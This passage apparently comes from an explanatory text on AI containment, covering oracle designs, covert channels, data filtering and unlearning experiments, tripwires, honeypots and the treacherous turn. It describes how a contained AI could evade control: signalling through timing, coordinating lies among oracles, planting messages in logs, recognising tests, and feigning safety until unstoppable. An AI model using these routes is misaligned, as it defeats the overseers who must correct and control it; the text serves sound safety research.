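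Restricting the answers also leaves other signals uncontrolled. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy uses computer scientist Butler Lampson's 1973 distinction between legitimate channels, which designers provide for communication, and covert channels, which they never intended to carry messages. For example, a system that controlled its processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse code. The timing of an answer could also carry a message. If an accomplice could tell 16 different delays apart, the delay would carry four bits, more than twice as much as the three-way answer. A simple program could prevent this by releasing every answer after the same fixed interval.

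The protocol's main weakness is that people would have to keep following it. The experts must recognise when two answers are equally likely and equally harmless, which may be hard for any question important enough to ask. People also write the unintelligent programs and can rewrite them. If an oracle had answered 50 small questions correctly, its owners would have a strong reason to try a larger one, even if it never asked them to. Yampolskiy does not expect the protocol to hold indefinitely and offers it as a way to gain time to find a permanent solution.

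### Resets, simulated worlds and several oracles

Developers could reset the oracle after every answer, not only after tests, so that it cannot remember which arguments worked on a guard. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks this above simulated worlds and above limiting what goes into the box, because it prevents some long-term plans from forming. But guards remember earlier answers, and their next question may reveal what the oracle said. Identical copies of the oracle might also pursue a plan without any memory, since each could work out what the others would probably have done. Resets also make the oracle less convenient, because guards have to explain the background again before each follow-up question.

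Simulated worlds mislead the system about where it is. Developers could run it on a virtual machine inside another virtual machine, so that if it broke out of the inner one, it would enter a second artificial environment where they could observe it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers this useful mainly for an oracle that answers highly technical questions. A system that proves theorems may need no information about the outside world, but one that advises on an epidemic needs a great deal, and each true detail makes the deception harder to maintain. A system that suspected further layers might behave well until it was confident that it had reached the last one.

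Developers could also put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate with one another, and show the guard an answer only if they all agree. An oracle that wanted to deceive the guard would then need the others to tell the same lie. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that this is unlikely if the oracles differ considerably and do not know one another's motives, so telling the truth may be the only way for any of them to get an answer to the guard.

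This method conflicts with throttling. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so two oracles that both lie will always agree. With three possible answers, two are false, and lying oracles that choose between them at random will agree half the time. If the correct answer is a number between 1 and 1,000, they will agree only once in 999 cases on average. Comparison therefore works best with answers that are long enough to make coincidences rare, but precise enough for honest oracles to give the same one. A number can meet both conditions, but an essay can't, because two honest oracles are very unlikely to write identical essays.

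Even with long answers, the oracles may not choose their lies at random. Oracles trained on similar data could tell the same lie because it was the most obvious one, or because it served a goal they shared. They could also make the same honest mistake. A guard who saw three oracles agree would then trust a wrong answer more than if only one had given it.

### The counterfactual oracle

All of these measures are meant to make it harder for the oracle to influence its guards, which it may want to do. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs meant to stay safe even if the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and could say at least one thing that would get it released. The paper models the oracle as an agent that maximises its reward and would receive the largest possible reward by escaping.

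Their counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. People ask for some quantity F that they will be able to measure later, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle gives an answer, o.
2. A chance event, called an erasure, occasionally hides the answer.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read its answer.
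4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic program records it, waits until F is known, and rewards the oracle according to how accurate it was.

The reward function is

R = I<sub>E</sub> × S(F, o)

where I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting its true expectation of F. One such rule from the family that Armstrong and O'Rourke use is S(F, o) = 2Fo − o². If the oracle expects F to be 100, its expected score is 200o − o², which is highest when o is 100.

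Suppose erasures happen 1% of the time. The share price will be about 100 if nobody sees a forecast, but investors trust the oracle so much that they will push the price to whatever figure it announces. The table compares an honest forecast of 100 with a manipulative one of 150. The last column shows the reward for an ordinary oracle, which people score by the same rule after reading and acting on its answer.

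| Answer | Score if the answer stays hidden | Counterfactual oracle's expected reward | Ordinary oracle's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 | 10,000 |
| 150 | 7,500 | 0.01 × 7,500 = 75 | 22,500 |

The ordinary oracle does better by announcing 150 and making it come true. (If people scored it on squared error instead, the two answers would tie, so accuracy would give it no reason to prefer the honest one.) The counterfactual oracle does better by announcing 100. In the 99% of cases where investors read its answer and move the price, it receives no reward, regardless of what they do. In the remaining 1%, nobody reads the answer, so the price stays near 100 and a forecast of 150 would be wrong.

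The same reasoning applies to a message that would persuade a guard to open the box. If the guard reads it, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. If an erasure hides it, there is nobody to persuade, and the message scores badly as a forecast. The erasure probability doesn't affect this comparison, since it multiplies the reward for every answer equally. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the design as a coin toss between a read mode and a reward mode. The answer affects the world only in read mode and the reward only in reward mode. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) also concludes, from a diagram of causal dependencies, that the oracle has no incentive to change the actual state of the world, because that state no longer affects the reward.

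The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The oracle must care only about this reward, and only until it shuts down. If it had acquired some other goal in training, an answer that earned no reward might still serve that goal. The design therefore relies on motivation selection as well as capability control.
- The oracle must be unable to predict or influence the erasure. If it knew that people would read a particular answer, every possible answer would earn zero, and it would have no reason to prefer the true one.
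- The automatic scoring program must resist manipulation, because it still receives the answer when people do not.
- The question must have an answer that the program can measure. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if people actually test the treatment after an erasure.
- People must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle expected them to do so, it would predict a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer.

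The last condition would be hard for the guards to follow. If 1% of answers were erased, they would have to accept losing about ten in every thousand, even if one of them concerned an epidemic. They would have strong reasons to look at the hidden answer or ask again, and an oracle that expected them to do so would regain its incentive to influence them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. People could then read every answer, but they would have to trust that the system actually planned this way.

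Training would also be slow, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. With a 1% chance of erasure, 500 training examples would require about 50,000 questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was published, the company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise make a profit of 6 would therefore make 7.8 if that figure were published as its forecast. The network's error fell to zero when its answers stayed hidden, but not when people read them.

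Heitzig considers this gap between the predicted world and the actual one a basic flaw. Anyone who reads the oracle's answer knows that the assumption behind it, that nobody reads it, is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes the wrong world. This objection is strongest for questions like the founder's, where the outcome depends largely on the reader's reaction. It matters less for warnings. City officials who ask how many people the next flood will kill want to know what would happen if they did nothing, so that they can prevent those deaths.

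Heitzig's alternative accounts for readers' reactions but gives the oracle no choice of answer. The oracle reports a range instead of a single number, and a fixed mathematical rule selects the smallest range that remains correct however readers narrow it down. In simple cases, the range runs from the outcome without any information to the self-fulfilling forecast. For the fictional company, the range would be 6 to 10.5, since a forecast of 10.5 produces a profit of exactly 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5). This assumes that readers respond to a range much as they would to some number within it. The oracle cannot favour one self-fulfilling answer over another, but its answer is less precise.

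### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design combines short answers with conditions that throttling alone lacks. People draw up a list of permitted answers, L, containing only those they are confident could not lead to the oracle's release. They might do this by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. The oracle would still prefer to give an answer that set it free, but the list would not include one.

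For example, L could contain ten companies, and the question could be which company's shares will do best over the next week. The oracle names one, people act on the answer, and its reward depends on where that company finishes:

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of answers on the list and r(o) is the rank of the chosen company. Choosing the best performer earns a reward of (10 − 1)/9 = 1, choosing the third best earns 7/9, and choosing the worst earns 0.

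The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are safe separately but dangerous together. The same problem arises if people divide a question between two oracles. Suppose they believe that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they have to wait for both halves, each oracle could supply part of a dangerous 10-bit message and share in the reward for escaping. Under the same 5-bit limit, guards could ask only three questions with three possible answers each, unless they could check and reward each answer before asking the next question.

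A low-bandwidth oracle can still make its own forecasts come true, because people read its answers and may act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle responds. A question about tomorrow's weather qualifies, since the forecast does not change the weather. A question about share prices may not, because investors might buy shares in whichever company the oracle names and so push up the price.

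This restriction makes the oracle less useful because it can only select from options that people have already thought of. It could choose the most promising of 32 research projects, but it could not design a new one. Its choice would also be hard to judge, since nobody would see how the other projects might have turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. They allow the assessment to be entirely subjective. This makes the oracle useful for a much wider range of questions, but it also gives the oracle a reason to choose projects that will impress the assessors, who may also be its guards.

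A counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length, so it could do a great deal of harm if its motives were not what its developers assumed. A low-bandwidth oracle with the wrong motives could say only what is on its list, although it might pick the most damaging item. Developers could combine the designs, using a short list as protection in case the incentive fails, but they would have to accept the drawbacks of both.

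### Training without a reward for influence

Companies do not train today's chatbots under either design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) says that standard training with human feedback rewards a model for how its outputs affect the people who evaluate them. This is nearly the opposite of a counterfactual oracle, which gets no reward for any answer that people read.

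Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, whose central component only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Earlier work on oracles tried to confine a superintelligence that already had its own goals, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train the predictor inside the box so that it probably never develops any. It learns from a fixed set of data, and the consequences of its published answers never affect its training. The data also distinguish between a fact and somebody's claim about it, so the predictor treats human wishes and arguments as evidence to explain rather than something to imitate.

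Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors should be rare among those the training could produce, and nothing in the training favours them. However, the result depends heavily on the assumptions, and the authors specify what the system for labelling facts and claims must achieve but do not yet provide a way to build it.

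A separate guardrail would withhold an answer if the predictor estimated that releasing it would raise the risk of harm above a set threshold. This could block some true answers that are dangerous to publish, which neither a proper scoring rule nor a limit on length is designed to do. The proof does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who use accurate predictions to cause harm. People could also build the predictor into an agent that acts on its answers, and such an agent could have the goals that the predictor lacks.

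## Stunting and the pressure to undo it

Stunting reduces a system's abilities, which limits on its answers leave unchanged. A stunted system might be worse at getting past its guards, and could do less if it succeeded. This is difficult for the guards, who have to work every day with a system they know could be better. They can improve it by giving it a faster computer, a document or a search tool, often without thinking of this as loosening a safety measure.

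### Ways to weaken a system

Slow hardware gives guards more time to notice a problem and respond. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes an enforced limit on how fast a model can run.

A speed limit would have to cover the number of copies as well as the speed of each one. If a system does a 40-hour week of human work in one hour, slowing it down 40 times brings it to human pace, but running 40 copies restores the lost output. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that copies trained in different skills could share information and work together better than any human committee. Even a limit that covered both speed and copies would only delay the conclusions that the system was able to reach.

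Reducing a system's memory limits how much material it can consider at once and how long a plan it can keep track of. Guards can easily undo this limit by accident. A guard who is tired of explaining the same project every morning might keep a file of notes and paste it in at the start of each session, which gives the system much of its memory back.

Developers can limit what a system knows by training it on a single domain, such as peptide chemistry, which produces a specialised tool. They can also train it on almost everything except particular subjects, such as biological weapons, which leaves a general system with gaps.

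### Too weak to be useful or too strong to be safe

Bostrom thinks stunting poses a dilemma. If developers stunt a system too much, they end up with just another piece of "dumb" software, but if they stunt it too little, it may be clever enough to overcome its handicaps. *Superintelligence 13* describes the target as a system that is useful but cannot improve itself to the point where its developers lose control of it.

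A system may be poor at one task and far better than people at another, so no single setting is right for every task, and developers can't simply increase its ability slowly and stop as soon as it becomes useful. Members of the reading group disagreed about whether this makes stunting easier or harder. One compared stunting to giving drugs to a person. Stimulants meant to improve the whole mind have unwanted effects on appetite and mood, whereas sedatives work reliably because they slow everything down. On this view, developers should slow all communication between the system's parts instead of trying to adjust each ability.

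Another member saw the variety of abilities as an advantage, because developers could block the dangerous ones separately, and proposed a list of forbidden subjects that included computing, genetics and explosives. The member accepted that the resulting system would be of limited use, but thought it could make a good service robot. A critic replied that nobody could remove programming ability this way, since understanding structure is probably integral to general intelligence.

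The critic's point is serious for any general system, because finding a mistake in a chemistry simulation takes much the same reasoning as finding a security flaw in an operating system. Facts about a particular virus are easier to separate from the rest of what a system knows, so most experiments on stunting have tried to remove knowledge rather than skill.

### How much a system can work out for itself

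Withholding knowledge works only if the system cannot reconstruct it. According to Danaher's summary for IEET, Bostrom thinks a seemingly narrow set of data may imply facts that nobody wrote down, or bear on other fields in ways people do not yet understand. A sufficiently intelligent system could also discover a good deal by reasoning alone. For instance, a file of peptide measurements might show that most experiments were run at about 20°C and that results rarely arrived on two days of each week. From these patterns, a capable system could begin to guess at the people who produced the data.

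Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report a rare measurement of something similar in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein language model learns to predict missing parts of protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns to predict words. They trained such models with and without viral proteins, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and tested how well each predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models' score rose by 0.196 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory rankings. The score of the models trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071, or 36% as much.

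The larger filtered models therefore learned something about viruses from other proteins, some of them close relatives of the viral ones. But they missed most of the improvement that unfiltered models gained with size, so the gap between the two widened. This is evidence that greater capability does not quickly make up for missing data, at least in models that only recognise patterns. Bostrom's argument concerns a system that could reason about what was missing, which these models cannot do.

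Fragments of a forbidden subject may also slip past the filter. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. Users could still get some basic French from it.

### What a question gives away

Guards add to a system's knowledge whenever they use the system. Suppose a chemist asks a system that knows only about peptides which of two compounds would better survive three days in a delivery van in August. From the question, the system can infer that people send goods by road, the journey takes days, some months are hotter than others, and the sender may not be able to afford refrigeration.

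*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that guards cannot know how much they reveal in this way. The argument again uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. An ideal reasoner would consider every program that could have produced the data it received and give more weight to the shorter ones, because they are simpler explanations. No algorithm can calculate these weights exactly, but a superintelligence would come closer than people can. A guard who tries to estimate what the system will infer from a question may therefore miss some of its inferences, and would never find out about the mistake.

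The argument shows that the leak is hard to measure, not that it is always large. At Shannon's rate of about one bit per character, a 20-word question carries roughly 120 bits. That could in principle pick out one possibility among more than 10<sup>36</sup>, but only for a system that already had those possibilities to choose among. A ten-page report of 5,000 words carries as much information as 250 such questions, and a search tool removes any practical limit. For most projects, the greater risk probably comes from what guards deliberately supply to get better answers.

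### Experiments on withheld knowledge

The nearest present-day equivalent of stunting is an attempt to keep dangerous knowledge out of language models, mainly to protect models whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version used a second program to recheck the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless.

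The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material, but the models remained largely ignorant of it after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within several hundred steps.

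The same result is less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. In their own largest protein model, restoring the ability to predict viral sequences cost between $47 and $79. Both figures assume that whoever undoes the filtering already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle for an outsider, since the dataset they used and its tests had cost over $200,000 to make. Data is much less of an obstacle for the developer, who may still have all the documents that the filter removed.

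Two studies from 2026 test stronger methods, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

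In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) go further and train the model to be bad at the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step in the opposite direction, which makes the model worse at predicting a sample of the medical documents they had filtered out. They compare this with filtering alone and with RMU, an unlearning method that tries to make a finished model forget a subject by scrambling its internal representation of it.

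The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The "added error" columns show, on a logarithmic scale, how much less probability the filtered model assigns to the correct answers than an unfiltered model does. The last column shows how much medical text the filtered model needs to predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model does.

| Method | Added error in medicine | Added error in biology | Retraining needed (tokens) |
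|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering words and phrases | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

The unlearned model needs only about one and a half times as much retraining as a model with filtered documents, whereas the suppressed model needs 20 times as much. Yet a guard who only questioned these models would think the unlearned one was the most ignorant. Every method also damages knowledge the developers wanted to keep. This is part of Bostrom's dilemma, and the biology column shows how large the damage is.

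Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text on which Glarou and Jaggi first trained the model. This seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, whose models withstood retraining on more than a hundred times as many tokens. However, *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the text of articles. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it knows much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one after much longer retraining.

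### Why forgetting is easier to reverse

Other research supports the view that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an earlier paper in which researchers attacked unlearned models and concluded that existing methods mainly obscure knowledge rather than remove it. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to models learning to suppress the knowledge while keeping it intact. Further training then has to remove only the suppression. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which retraining recovered more than 88% of what models had supposedly forgotten.

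Guards could reverse this kind of forgetting without meaning to. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents. Some of the models relied on circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics. These models quickly regained the forbidden knowledge, but the filtered models did not, since they had never learned it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* warns that quantization can also bring knowledge back. Developers quantize a model by storing its parameters less precisely, usually to make it cheaper to run, and may not know that this affects a safety measure.

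### When a person supplies what is missing

Filtering protects much less once the missing knowledge is in the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, which is a reason to use both methods. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

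The experiment does not show that a document can fully replace training, because finding an answer in a short passage is easier than carrying out a long project with unfamiliar knowledge. Rathi and Radford still worry that sufficiently capable models could learn a missing subject from a few examples in a conversation or a search tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, gives the same warning about external tools.

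O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little to the risk of misuse if a malicious person could easily find the same dangerous information with a search tool. This does not help with containment, where the worry is what the system itself might do with the information. A guard who attached a search tool to a system that knew nothing about computer networks would remove that limit, even if every page the system found was public.

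The difficulties in the retraining experiments are also those an outsider would face. A guard already has access to the system and permission to change it, and may have good reasons for each change. The chemist in the earlier example might add a shipping manual one week and a supplier's correspondence the next. A colleague might then attach a programming tool because calculations by hand take too long. Nobody would have decided to turn the peptide system into a general one, but each addition would make it harder to go back because people would come to rely on the results.

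Some proposals deliberately keep a limit easy for developers to reverse. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the missing material later without starting again. This would help against misuse by strangers, but the limit on a contained system would then depend on whoever decided which users to trust.

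Developers may not have withheld much in the first place. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual kinds of harm to future work. Rathi and Radford report that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering explained precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked.

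### What this implies for a general system

These experiments used small models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when their unfiltered model passed 50% on a four-choice test of biology related to biological threats, where guessing would score 25%. Filtering has worked better on larger models in both medicine and virology, but Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse if larger models learn from the few samples that a filter misses. If that happened, they see a possible advantage, because a model that had to work out a missing subject step by step would write down more of its reasoning, which would give monitoring programs more to examine.

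Whether filtering works probably depends more on the kind of ability than on the size of the model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Persuasion is more like the second group, because a system could learn about it from novels, advertisements, court records and ordinary conversation, and a developer who removed all of these would have little left to train on. Filtering may therefore keep a general system from learning about a particular pathogen, but there is little reason to expect it to make the system bad at influencing its guards.

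### Domain-limited systems

One reply to Bostrom's dilemma is that a system can be excellent in one domain and weak everywhere else, as protein models already are. Maiwald and colleagues note that specialised biological models are driving rapid progress in biotechnology. Yet such models may never have been trained on a sentence of English. Leaving viral proteins out of their training data hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Someone could still use such a model to help design a pathogen, but a model that outputs only protein data has no obvious way to persuade a guard to do anything.

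This reply requires developers to verify that the limit is real. Questioning the system is a poor test, because its answers may not reveal knowledge it still has, as happened with the unlearned models. Retraining a copy is more informative, because if the forbidden ability returns after very little training, the knowledge was probably there all along. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who regard resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. Developers can use tripwires to detect abilities that appear later.

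*Keep the Future Human* describes attested training, which would give developers cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computing used to train a model. An inspector could then confirm that a peptide system had been trained only on peptide data, but could not rule out that it had inferred other things from that data.

Neither check covers what guards add afterwards, so the kind of input the model accepts also matters. A guard cannot paste an email into a model that accepts only amino acid sequences. But the guard could let a general chatbot use that model as a tool, and the combined system would no longer be limited to proteins.

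## Tripwires and the people who restart the system

Isolation, restricted answers and stunting are limits that developers set in advance, and any of them can fail unnoticed. A tripwire detects signs of such a failure and stops the system automatically, so the guards don't have to recognise the danger in time. But after every shutdown, somebody has to decide whether to turn the system back on.

### What a tripwire can watch

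The simplest tripwires monitor behaviour. For instance, a program might halt a system that tries to open a network connection or read a file outside its own folder. Babcock and colleagues include intrusion detection systems, which find code running where it should not. They argue that these make layered barriers more valuable, because a failed attempt to break out then has consequences and the AI cannot keep the progress it has made.

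Suppose each attempt on a barrier has a 1% chance of success. A system that can try 100 times unnoticed has a 63% chance of getting through. If a tripwire detects 90% of failed attempts and halts the system, the chance falls to about 1.1%, because the system rarely gets a second try. This assumes the system stays off. If people restart it unchanged after each alarm until it has made 100 attempts, the chance is 63% again.

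Other tripwires measure ability, for example with a weekly test of hacking skill. A system that improved quickly could exceed the limit the day after one test and keep running until the next. Developers also have to choose the limit before they know which score is dangerous.

A tripwire can also monitor the content of the system's processing for signs of, for example, a plan to deceive its developers. Babcock and colleagues call this a semantic tripwire. They compare it to the *assert* statement in programming, which stops the program if a stated condition is false. In 2017 they thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires, because nobody knew what algorithms an AGI would use. They recommended starting with technical tripwires, which require no understanding of the system's plans. One example is a check for changes to the system's own code.

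Language models have since made a rough semantic tripwire possible, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reading its reasoning and reviewing its actions. AISI's tests also indicate that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

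A good container keeps the system from removing its tripwires or inspecting them in detail, but the guards would also have to keep those details secret. A developer who described the tripwires in a project document and later gave the system the whole project folder would undo this protection without changing any code.

### From the alarm to the restart

A typical sequence has four steps:

1. A monitoring program compares what it measures with a limit that people have set.
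2. If the measurement passes the limit, the tripwire stops the system, perhaps by ending the session or cutting its network connection.
3. People examine the logs to find out whether the danger was real and what caused the alarm.
4. They restart the system as it was, change something and then restart it, or leave it off.

Some monitors detect a problem but don't automatically stop the system. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can trigger either automated safeguards or human review. If it triggers only a review, the system may keep acting while somebody reads the alert, so containment depends on how quickly that person responds.

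The logs are also a risk, because a system that expected a shutdown could leave a message in them for investigators. Babcock and colleagues suggest that a tripwire might need to censor the details of what happened, which would make the cause harder to find. Developers could reduce this trade-off by giving the full logs only to investigators who have no authority to restart the system.

In 2026, AISI had to decide whether to restart some of its own tests after AI agents acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them, which it lists in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026): tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests. On 1 October it announced that it had made the changes and could resume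 most testing.

People, rather than a tripwire, ordered this pause, but it illustrates a good practice for the fourth step. AISI published its conditions in August, which made it harder to accept weaker ones once staff wanted to get back to work. A weakness remains because AISI both wanted to resume the tests and decided whether it had met the conditions, though it had support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

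### Bait and random checks

Developers can also leave bait where the system has no permission to go, such as a file of passwords that no task requires, or a network port that appears to lead to the internet but only sets off an alarm. Security engineers call this a honeypot, and Babcock and colleagues expect research on honeypots to help in designing fake escape paths. Bait should cause few false alarms, because a system that follows its instructions has little reason to touch it. But a system asked to tidy a disk might set off an alarm by opening every file.

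Bait may also deter escape. If a box has one real exit and nine fake ones that look identical, a system that picks one at random has a 90% chance of setting off the alarm. A cautious system might then leave all ten alone.

Random checks look for bad answers instead of forbidden actions. As with the oracles discussed earlier, guards choose which answers to test only after the system has given them. Suppose they test 1,000 answers in full and find nothing wrong. If a fraction *p* of all answers is bad, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. Setting it equal to 5% gives

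(1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003

The guards can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, in the sense that a higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. But a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 bad answers in a million. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the guards would need about 30,000 clean tests.

The calculation also requires that the system cannot tell which answers people will test. If it recognised 90% of the tests and always behaved well on them, the same clean result would show only that its failure rate on other answers was below about 3%. If it recognised every test, the result would show nothing about its other answers.

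Choosing the tests afterwards avoids most of this problem, but guards can choose only answers they can check. A system could be accurate about week-long chemistry experiments but unreliable about the next 20 years, and guards could check only its answers about the experiments.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate tripwire produces mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is dangerous, and the tripwire catches 99% of dangerous sessions but also halts 1% of harmless ones. Among a million sessions, 100 are dangerous and the tripwire catches 99 of them. It also halts 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, or about 100 false alarms for each real one.

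The table shows what happens if developers change the tripwire:

| Arrangement, per million sessions | False alarms | Dangerous sessions caught | Dangerous sessions missed | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, with 1% false alarms | 9,999 | 99 | 1 | 101 |
| Catches 99.9%, with 1% false alarms | 9,999 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Higher limit: catches 80%, with 0.1% false alarms | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 12.5 |
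| Two independent tripwires of the first kind, which must both trigger | 100 | 98 | 2 | 1 |

Catching more of the dangerous sessions barely changes the proportion of alarms that are false, because harmless sessions cause nearly all the alarms. A second tripwire helps a great deal, but only if the two make different mistakes. Two monitoring programs that both mistake ordinary network maintenance for an attack would still halt many of the same harmless sessions.

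### How people undo a tripwire

A company that runs 1,000 sessions a day with the first tripwire would get about ten alarms a day, of which roughly one every ten days would be real. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99% of the time. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers could ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false positives, with disastrous results.

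Even careful reviewers would make mistakes. If they wrongly cleared only 5% of real alarms, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that they would clear at least one of the 99 real alarms in a million sessions would be over 99%. Babcock and colleagues suggest testing human supervision with varied drills, which they class as medium containment. If a manager occasionally inserted a staged but realistic alarm, reviewers would see serious cases more often, and the manager would learn how many they miss.

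Reviewers may also accept the system's own account of what happened, since asking it is often the fastest way to learn why it opened a particular file. The explanation may well be true, but if the alarm was real, the system may be trying to mislead them. A team that wants to get back to work may also check a plausible story about a configuration error less carefully than it should.

A more conscientious team might fix the problem it found and restart the system. Suppose the system sets off an alarm by sending data through a printer connection. The team disconnects the printer, and the alarms stop. The team has removed one route, but it may not know why the system was sending the data or whether the system has other routes that the tripwire doesn't cover.

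Repeated fixes can also select for failures that the tripwire cannot detect. For example, each new version of a system might have a 10% chance of being safe, an 85% chance of being unsafe and setting off the tripwire, and a 5% chance of being unsafe without setting it off. The tripwire would catch 94% of unsafe versions, but if the team kept making new versions until one passed, that version would have a one in three chance of being unsafe.

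Finally, people may raise the limit. In the example above, a higher limit removes 90% of the false alarms, and the team sees the benefit within a day. The tripwire also misses 19 more dangerous sessions per million, and nobody receives an alert about those. A team whose competitor was about to release a similar product would be especially tempted to raise the limit.

### The treacherous turn

Tripwires can detect danger only if a dangerous system shows signs of it. In a scenario Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, the system would show none until it was too late. Suppose a system has aims that its developers would reject, and understands that they would change it or switch it off if they found out. Its best strategy is to behave as a safe system would until it is too strong for anybody to stop. This good behaviour would also lead people to give it more access, which could help it reach that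 point sooner.

Bait is a poor defence against such a system. Suppose developers initially think there is a 20% chance that their system is dangerous, and they know that a safe system would never take the bait. If a dangerous system would take it 90% of the time, then seeing the system leave it alone lowers that chance to 2.4%. But if a dangerous system would suspect a trap and take the bait only 5% of the time, the chance is still 19.2%. The developers would see the same result in both cases, so they couldn't tell how much the result should reassure them without knowing how wary a dangerous system would be.

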